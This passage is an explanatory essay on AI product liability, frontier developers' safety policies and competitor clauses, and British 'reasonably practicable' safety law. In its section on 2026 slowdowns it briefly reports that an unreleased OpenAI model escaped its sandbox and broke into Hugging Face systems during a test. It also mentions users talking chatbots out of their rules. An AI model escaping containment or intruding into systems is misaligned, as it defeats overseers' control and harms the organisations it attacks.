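The developer will want the court to describe the defect narrowly. The defect might be that its chatbot recommended a dangerous mixture of medicines after ninety messages about gardening, in a conversation that no test then available would have found. If a court described the defect as "AI models sometimes make harmful mistakes", no AI developer could ever use the defence, yet European legislators kept the defence while deliberately bringing AI within the directive. *Feldman* also helps the developer. The court asked when the company could have known that its drug stained teeth, even though everyone knows that new drugs can have unexpected side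 effects.

In reply, the claimant can cite the infected blood case, which the blood service lost even though it could not tell which bags were infected. An AI developer can be in much the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests find dangerous medical advice in 1 in 100,000 long conversations, and that users have 20 million such conversations a year. The developer can expect about 200 of them to contain dangerous advice, but does not know which. The European Union's recitals also support the claimant, because under them a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm.

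In Europe, the lack of an explanation may even help the claimant. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

A defect should be described specifically enough for a developer to act on it by testing for it, adding a safeguard or warning users. "Stained teeth" is specific enough, while "harmful mistakes" is too vague and the exact conversation about gardening and medicines is too narrow. On this approach, the defence should fail for invented facts, safeguards that weaken in long conversations and users who talk a model out of its rules, because developers have known about all of these for years. Developers would also struggle to argue that a biological or cyber danger was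 undiscoverable after describing it in their own safety frameworks.

The defence could still cover a new type of failure. But for a chatbot with millions of users, the first complaints might arrive within days, and the defence would be doubtful for any later injury.

A developer that loses a state-of-the-art defence is not automatically liable, because the claimant must still prove a defect. A European developer can argue that the public does not expect a chatbot to be right every time. A notice that AI makes mistakes helps the developer little, since a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. In the United States, where courts are considering whether a chatbot is a product, a claimant who alleges a design defect will usually also need to propose a safer design.

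### Does a competitor's safeguard prove that a safer design was feasible?

Under the Texas Supreme Court's reasoning, the best evidence an injured user could have would be a rival's chatbot that already monitors long conversations and gives dangerous advice a fifth as often as the one they used.

The developer can argue that the safeguard would not have worked in its own product, or that the rival kept the method secret. It can also argue that the safeguard itself causes harm. If monitoring prevents eight injuries a year but blocks good advice that would have prevented six others, the net gain is only two, and a jury might conclude that the chatbot was reasonably safe without it. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a jury that finds a feasible alternative existed must still decide whether that alternative was reasonable and whether its absence made the product not reasonably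 safe.

European developers can also point out that a rival's safer chatbot cannot prove a defect on its own. The 1985 directive prevented courts from calling a product defective solely because someone later sold a better one, and the new directive extends this protection to better products that were already on the market. The rival's chatbot can still affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect. Burton thought that courts should compare a product with others on the market, taking price into account, but should not ask whether the producer could have done what its rivals did. On that view, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it was unable to copy a rival's safeguard.

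The developer's own repair shows that a safer chatbot is possible, but the Texas judges accepted that an invention may not be feasible until a manufacturer has had time to put it into use. The developer can say that the repair still needed three months of work on the day of release. However, the claimant can propose a simpler change instead. Ending conversations before the safeguards weaken, or refusing questions about doses after a certain number of messages, might have taken a day to set up and prevented the same injury.

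## Why frontier developers measure themselves against competitors

In court, a rival's safeguard usually counts against a developer that lacks it. But under their own safety frameworks, several frontier developers may also require less of themselves if a rival lacks a safeguard.

### The argument from competition

The public cares much more about the total risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon than about whose model helped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues on this basis that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

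Deliberate misuse is the clearest case. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and four of them block nearly all requests for help with a weapon. If the fifth blocks none, an attacker can use the fifth model. The other four developers' safeguards then add little safety, and they have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate questions from biologists. These safeguards would become valuable only once the fifth developer adopted them too.

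The argument about pausing is more speculative. A developer that stops for six months may end up with worse models than its rivals and lose staff, customers and influence over policy. Whether this makes the world less safe depends on who takes the lead. If the new leader is just as careful, the pause does a lot of harm to the developer but very little to society.

Some safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement alone. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy in February, it cited a report by the research institute RAND on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model. RAND's strictest security level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

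Anthropic still sees some use in acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy responsible practices because employees and customers reward them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

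The two arguments are compatible if rivals copy only the safeguards that are easy to adopt. They might copy a filter for weapons questions, for example, but not a year-long pause. But both arguments favor Anthropic staying at the front of the industry, which is also what its investors want, so outsiders have reason to check them carefully.

### Anthropic's competitor clause before 2026

Under its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, quote the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for the defence.

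The second version, in October 2024, no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. A footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The rival now only had to be less careful than Anthropic, which will often be true of some developer in a competitive industry.

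The policy's main text gave a much firmer impression. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the next capability threshold, or if it had passed that threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took this as a promise to pause.

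### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's own announcement gives more reasons. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act as well. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials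 end. Governments were also paying more attention to economic growth and competitiveness than to safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, he argued that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not match them. The policy's footnotes support this. But a commenter on the post cited an earlier piece about such commitments, which said that developers would delay AI if their safeguards were not ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same piece also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

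The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly at the most advanced capability levels. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not make much use of its models. It also recommends controls that restrict the developer's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic's plan for itself at that level consists of ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better testing of its safeguards. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

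Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did less. Under the new one, it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same safeguards, but when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, the new policy gives it more room to proceed than the old one did.

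Anthropic has revised version 3.0 several times. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company may pause even when none of its commitments about competitors requires it to. Version 3.2 gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The Trust can now request an outside review of the company's risk assessments and must approve the reviewers.

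In July, version 3.4 narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration, so it would not count a case in which AI tools double the speed of research but other obstacles halve it, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged.

### Three competitor scenarios

Version 3.4 contains commitments for three situations. The first two involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and in a way that seems likely to accelerate further.

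In the first situation, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

In the second, competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that its own risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

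The third, "general upleveling", does not require a highly capable model. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard's performance. This resembles Judge Hand's reasoning about tugs and radios, except that Anthropic need not delay a release while it catches up.

These commitments to delay do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most. If three developers are a few months apart and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to the company.

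Both duties to delay also depend on evidence about rivals, who keep much of their work secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. If it is unsure whether a rival is six months or six weeks behind, it does not have "clear evidence" of a lead, so the first duty does not apply.

### Admitting that the risk is high

A developer that compares itself with its rivals could use the comparison to avoid saying how dangerous its own models are. Version 3.4 is meant to prevent this. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to acknowledge in it when Anthropic thinks its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

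If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly justifies going ahead on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

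Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the Board and the Trust. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This prevents the people who want to release a model from accepting the argument on their own. But someone has to decide whether its role is major, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

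Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any Risk Report has relied on marginal risk, partly because Anthropic redacts the public versions. The August 2026 edition probably had little need to, since a developer whose absolute risk is low does not have to point to its competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in absolute terms in its section on misaligned AI, claiming for instance that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low.

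### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted quite negatively to the February rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release anyway would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and they object that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

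They became more positive after studying the policy closely. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that leaves a promise in its policy but will not follow it.

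An important argument for the rewrite, which Anthropic itself made, is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment and then invoked the competitor footnote, it would also have had a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not.

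The rewrite weakens the first incentive by making the declaration less burdensome, but it may also create a new one. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and cites its own small share, it must publish an uncomfortable comparison with its rivals and may need approval from the Board and the Trust. It can avoid both by judging the risk to be low. The duty to be candid about absolute risk therefore depends on good outside review.

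*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. This distrust also matters for the argument from competition, because developers have less reason to be careful if they cannot rely on their rivals' promises to be careful.

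### OpenAI and other developers

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it reduce its own requirements in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous capability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

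Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's equally capable model stops 40%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 41%. Whether it could go that far depends on the condition about overall risk. Weaker safeguards at OpenAI add little risk if every attacker already knows about the rival's model and can use it, but they could add a lot if many attackers only try the best-known chatbot.

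OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its own safeguards if a rival is careless, while Anthropic's three scenarios mostly commit it to doing more when rivals are careful or far behind. The difference is smaller in practice because Anthropic has moved its most demanding safeguards into the industry recommendations, so it has less to lower.

Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic. In its February 2025 framework, the company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

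In the frameworks they published in the same month, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon account for competitors in how they measure risk. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon's threshold for weapons refers to help beyond publicly available research and tools. Once a rival has released a dangerous capability, a company using such a test may no longer count its own model as adding enough to require safeguards, so it never has to announce that it is lowering them because of the rival.

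### Slowing down in 2026

In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators acted. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily delayed some of their work.

OpenAI was the first to pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's post the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for concern: its models had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level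 for cyberattacks.

A developer can pause training without delaying a product. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting about slowing down further. Chief executive Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement looked difficult.

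Anthropic's turn came after it announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The Swedish report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* story that the company had activated part of its policy. The details are in Anthropic's 10 November filing for its stock market listing, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares with earlier versions. The company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and that its current models had not shown this. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

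This was the first big test of the rewritten policy. Under the old one, Anthropic would have had to put much stronger safeguards in place, pause, or invoke the competitor footnote. Under version 3.4, the declaration puts into effect the company's own plans for security research, record-keeping and testing. Anthropic made the declaration based on a forecast, which fits the claim that developers more readily admit to reaching a threshold when it requires less of them. But a company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose its risks, so the filing is only modest evidence.

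On 30 November Anthropic announced delays, and reporters disagreed about what it was delaying. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delayed release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The fuller account by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, shows that Anthropic delayed both. It put back pre-training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

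Anthropic will use the six weeks to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it also will not use that model for research on improving future ones. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic appears to have based the decision on its general freedom to be cautious, which version 3.1 of the policy had spelled out in April. Neither of the policy's duties to delay seems to explain it. Amodei wrote that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a lasting lead. After the Hugging Face incident, it would also struggle to show that all its competitors had contained their risks.

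The commercial harm from a delay is hard to judge. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay takes up nearly half its lead. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term effect, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently did not regard a short delay as a disaster.

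On the same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the essay proposes a series of shared thresholds, and every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The essay does not define the first threshold. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and says that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position.

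Both companies still want the rest of the industry to slow down with them, and Amodei asks Congress in his essay to require it. He still rejects a complete halt, because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are too great to give up. The delays show that a frontier developer can stop some of its work for weeks without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. They are much weaker evidence that a developer could pause for a year, which it might need to do if it could not make a dangerous model safe.

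## What courts mean by reasonably practicable

British health and safety law mostly bases a firm's duties on the danger and what it would take to reduce it, whereas the competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks make a developer's duties depend on its rivals. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call a risk that meets this standard ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as the same test in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites such as chemical plants.

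### The case for the standard

Reasonable practicability normally requires a firm to do more than meet a numerical limit or match its peers, even though a firm judged only by one of those standards could stop there. If a plant's risk is already low but a £500 valve would halve it, the owner probably has to fit the valve. When a precaution becomes cheaper or someone invents a better one, the owner's duty grows without any change to the rules.

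The standard also directs effort to the greatest dangers, because only a serious risk justifies expensive precautions. It can often be applied without precise figures. If the valve is cheap enough, the owner should fit it whether the yearly chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3,000. Under a fixed limit of 1 in 2,000, that difference would determine whether the plant could operate at all.

One weakness of the standard is that a firm could satisfy it while running a very dangerous plant, if every useful precaution were ruinously expensive. HSE deals with this by also setting an upper limit on risk, which cost cannot normally justify exceeding.

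### Two deaths in mines

The usual test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when part of an underground road collapsed, and his widow sued the state body that ran Britain's coal mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not reasonably practicable.

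The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal asked only about the road that had collapsed, and the Board had not shown that securing it would have cost too much, so the widow won. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) still quotes that passage to pipeline operators.

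This test resembles the Hand formula but favours safety more. Suppose a precaution costs £3,000 and prevents an expected loss of £1,000. Hand's barge owner could leave it out, but Asquith's mine owner would probably have to take it, because a cost three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The mine owner also has to prove its case, whereas in negligence the injured person does.

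Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords ruled for the employer. Part of the roof of a gypsum mine fell and killed a worker. The cause was slickenside, an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The owner tested the roofs by tapping them and did not use props. The claimant argued that the owner could have propped every roof and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

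The Lords disagreed. Lord Reid thought that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless this would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. Here the danger was very rare, and propping would have taken considerable, though not prohibitive, trouble and expense. Props would also have been far from complete protection, and might have given the miners a false sense of security. The last two points are about whether the precaution works, so an employer can't decide the question just by comparing the danger with the cost. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could ever be the whole test.

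### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the phrase to employers generally. Section 2 protects a firm's employees, and section 3 protects other people its work may affect, including the public. A breach is a crime, but an injured person cannot sue under either section. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the older civil cases still influence how courts understand the phrase.

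Section 40 requires the defendant to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords considered what the prosecution must still prove. A worker had died when his dumper truck tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. *Proving it in reverse* (Horlock and Snarr, 2009) describes the issue as whether prosecutors had to identify particular acts or omissions by the employer, or only prove that a risk of injury existed.

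Lord Hope reasoned that sections 2 and 3 require a result, that people are safe. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not achieve this result, the employer must justify itself. According to a summary by LCCSA (2008), a London solicitors' association, prosecutors must give fair notice of their case but need not prove specific breaches. The blog post *Don’t mention rights* (2008) records that Lord Hope also accepted this reverse burden of proof despite the presumption of innocence. He limited the duties to material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against, since the law does not aim to remove every risk.

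A rule like section 40 would partly answer Gabriel Weil's objection that victims of an advanced AI system may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The developer would have to prove that it could not have done more, and it knows far more about its own system than a victim or a prosecutor does. But if nobody knows of a precaution that would work, the developer can probably prove that.

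An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. The European Commission argued that the British qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable" unlawfully limited this duty. The European Court of Justice (2007) dismissed the claim in *Commission v United Kingdom*. It held that the directive imposes a general duty but does not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British clause breached it. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, attributes the Commission's defeat to the lack of a clear argument backed by evidence, and Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complains that the judgment is unusually obscure.

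Australian courts use the same phrase. In *Slivak v Lurgi* (2001), which concerned a designer's duty to the people erecting its structure, Justice Gaudron of the High Court of Australia treated "reasonably practicable" as ordinary words that call for a value judgement. She drew some guidance from earlier cases, namely that the phrase is narrower than "physically possible", that a court must judge by what people knew at the time, and that it must balance the likelihood of the risk against the cost, time and trouble of averting it.

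*Baiada Poultry v The Queen* (2012) shows how much the burden of proof matters. A man died while contractors were loading chickens for Baiada, a poultry processor in Victoria. Baiada argued that it had hired experienced contractors and could rely on them to work safely. Under Victorian law, prosecutors had to prove that Baiada could reasonably have done more, and the trial judge had not properly explained this to the jury. The High Court quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. It held that proving a breach takes more than showing that a firm could have taken a further step that might have helped. In Britain, Baiada would have had to prove that hiring the contractors was enough.

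### A noise limit that an industry followed

*Baker v Quantum Clothing*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011 by three votes to two, is the main exception to the claim that a firm cannot stop reducing a risk once it meets a numerical limit. Mrs Baker began work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. Until 1989 she worked in noise that averaged about 85 decibels over the day, and it slightly damaged her hearing.

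In 1972 the government published a code of practice with a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day. (The scale is logarithmic, so 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of 85.) The code warned that the limit might not protect everyone, since some people are more easily deafened than others. It described its limits as maximum acceptable levels, not desirable ones. From 1976, firms could use a British Standard to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at lower levels, but hardly any did. Engineers advised their clients to comply with the code, and factory inspectors concentrated on noise above 90 decibels.

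The Factories Act 1961 required employers to make and keep every workplace safe, so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge, Inglis, found that neither cost nor difficulty had been a good reason for refusing to offer ear protection below 90 decibels. But he held that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when stricter European rules became known. He allowed them two years to respond and so dated their liability from 1990, which was too late for Mrs Baker's claim.

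The Court of Appeal awarded her two-thirds of £5,000. It held that what is safe cannot change with time, so noise that deafens some workers makes a factory unsafe even if everyone at the time thinks the risk acceptable. It also held that an official view of what was acceptable did not affect what was reasonably practicable. An average employer could have worked out the risk by early 1977 and should have supplied ear protectors by January 1978.

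### Whether "safe" changes with the times

A majority of the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Mance held that courts must judge safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, not today's. He quoted Lord Hobhouse's remark in an earlier case that deciding whether a machine is safe is not like deciding whether a bird is a sparrow or a sparrowhawk. The code had set the standard, so Mrs Baker's workplace was safe in law, and her employer did not have to show that ear protectors were not reasonably practicable.

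Lord Kerr, dissenting, thought that a place is either safe or not, however sincerely people believe it is. A court could therefore use what it knows now to decide that the factory was unsafe. Employers would still not be liable for undiscoverable dangers, since it cannot be reasonably practicable to guard against something nobody knows about. But the code these employers relied on contained a warning, and ear protectors were cheap. Lord Kerr was especially critical of an engineer who explained that clients had asked him how to comply with the code, not how to avoid foreseeable harm to their workers.

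Lord Clarke, the other dissenter, pointed out that employers can insure against unforeseeable risks more easily than employees can, and are better placed to investigate them.

The judges disagreed less about unknown dangers than about dangers that an industry knows about and tolerates. On the majority's reading, a worker must show that her workplace was unsafe by the standards of the time before the employer has to justify leaving out a precaution. If the whole industry accepts a danger, the case can end before anyone considers how cheap the precaution was. The dissent fits the purpose of the standard better, but the majority's decision overruled an earlier Court of Appeal case that had read the Act more strictly, as O'Leary notes in *Loud & clear?*.

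The majority let employers rely on codes only within limits. Lord Dyson said that a code may be no defence if heavy lobbying has weakened it, if it has fallen behind the science, or if everyone in the field, from employers to legislators, has been apathetic about the danger.

The judges also disagreed about gross disproportion. The Court of Appeal had required at least a substantial disproportion between cost and risk. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, while Lord Kerr insisted that the disproportion must be gross. Neither remark decided the case, because the majority had already found the workplace safe. If Lord Mance's view prevailed, the test would be much closer to the Hand formula, except that the burden of proof would be reversed.

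### How the regulator applies the test

HSE still follows *Edwards*. Its inspectors begin with good practice and use calculations only when that does not settle the matter. Bampton (2025), in a talk for occupational hygienists, lists inspectors' sources of good practice: approved codes, HSE guidance, recognised standards, and industry practice suited to the firm's activities. Good practice is the minimum, and where it fully controls the risk, the firm can usually skip a separate analysis of risks and costs, although its legal duty remains.

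Cost-benefit analysis is useful when good practice does not exist, is out of date or does not fit a complicated site. The firm estimates the harm that a measure would prevent, puts a money value on it and compares that value with the measure's cost. It then applies a disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit the cost may be before HSE accepts that it is grossly disproportionate. HSE does not let a firm rely on this analysis alone or use it to avoid established good practice.

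HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Slides from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) suggest that the factor rarely exceeds about 30.

### A worked example

HSE illustrated the method in a July 2004 draft, available as UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004). In the example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The plant will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. To find the benefit of eliminating the explosion, HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, the yearly probability and the number of years. The values per casualty were provisional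 figures for 2003.

| Harm | Number | Value of preventing each | Benefit per year | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £250 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £56 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £22 | £550 |
| Total | | | £328 | £8,200 |

The total is small because the chance of an explosion during the plant's life is only about 1 in 4,000. HSE thought a factor above 10 was unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

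The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. HSE's example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to later benefits. At the 1.5% a year that HSE allows for safety benefits, the £8,200 falls to about £6,800 and the ceiling to about £68,000. The probability matters much more. If the true probability were 3 in 100,000, the ceiling without discounting would be £246,000.

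HSE warns in its checklist that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a firm that has not used cautious figures cannot dismiss a measure just because it costs somewhat more than the ceiling. The company should therefore check its estimates before rejecting a £200,000 measure.

The method can conflict with HSE's own judgement. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as obviously proportionate. With the values and probability in the worked example, preventing those deaths would be worth about £47,000, so the cost would be 21 times the benefit. A firm using a disproportion factor of 10 could refuse to spend the money. The expense is obviously justified only if the explosion is fairly likely, and the likelihood of a rare disaster is usually the hardest thing to estimate.

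### What counts as a cost

A firm may count the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, training staff to use it, and shutting the plant solely to fit it, as well as any lasting loss of production. It may not count luxuries or costs that fall on other people. Any savings, such as lower running costs, reduce the total, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the same instruction.

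Production that a firm postpones counts for much less than production it loses. If an oil platform stops for repairs, the oil stays in the ground and the operator can sell it later, so the main loss is interest. Similarly, a developer that delays a chatbot for three months could not count three months' revenue as a loss if most of its customers would subscribe later.

A firm cannot justify omitting a safety measure by saying it can't afford it. Slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019) confirm that HSE will not consider a firm's size or financial position. If it did, people living near a struggling company's plant would be entitled to less protection than people living near a rich company's.

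It is less clear whether a firm can count a weaker competitive position as a cost of safety. The 2004 checklist mentions reputation, share price and market share only as things a firm might lose after an accident. HSE does not require firms to consider these losses, though they often help persuade firms to invest in safer technology. The checklist has no specific rule for customers who move to a rival while a firm makes its product safer. A permanent loss of sales resembles a permanent loss of production, so a firm could reasonably try to count it, but would have to prove the loss.

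Anthropic argues that a pause could leave the world less safe, because a careless rival might harm the public. That harm would have to count as a reason to think the pause prevents less harm than it seems to, rather than as a cost to Anthropic.

Objecting to a safety limit on competitive grounds can also count against an employer. In 1982 Courtaulds, a large textile group, opposed a proposed European limit of 85 decibels on economic and competition grounds, but did not argue that the noise was harmless. The trial judge in *Baker* treated this as evidence that Courtaulds understood the danger, and dated its potential liability from 1985, five years earlier than for ordinary employers.

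### Is the standard too vague?

A firm can commit a crime by misjudging what is reasonably practicable, yet HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on when a disproportion counts as gross. In the plant example, using a factor of 3 instead of 10 would cut the ceiling from £82,000 to about £25,000.

Defenders of the standard can reply that most firms never have to choose a factor, because they can follow good practice, and that a numerical limit is less precise than it looks if nobody can measure the risk accurately. These are good answers for an established industry such as pipelines, but they are weaker for AI, where there is little settled practice and risk estimates are poor.

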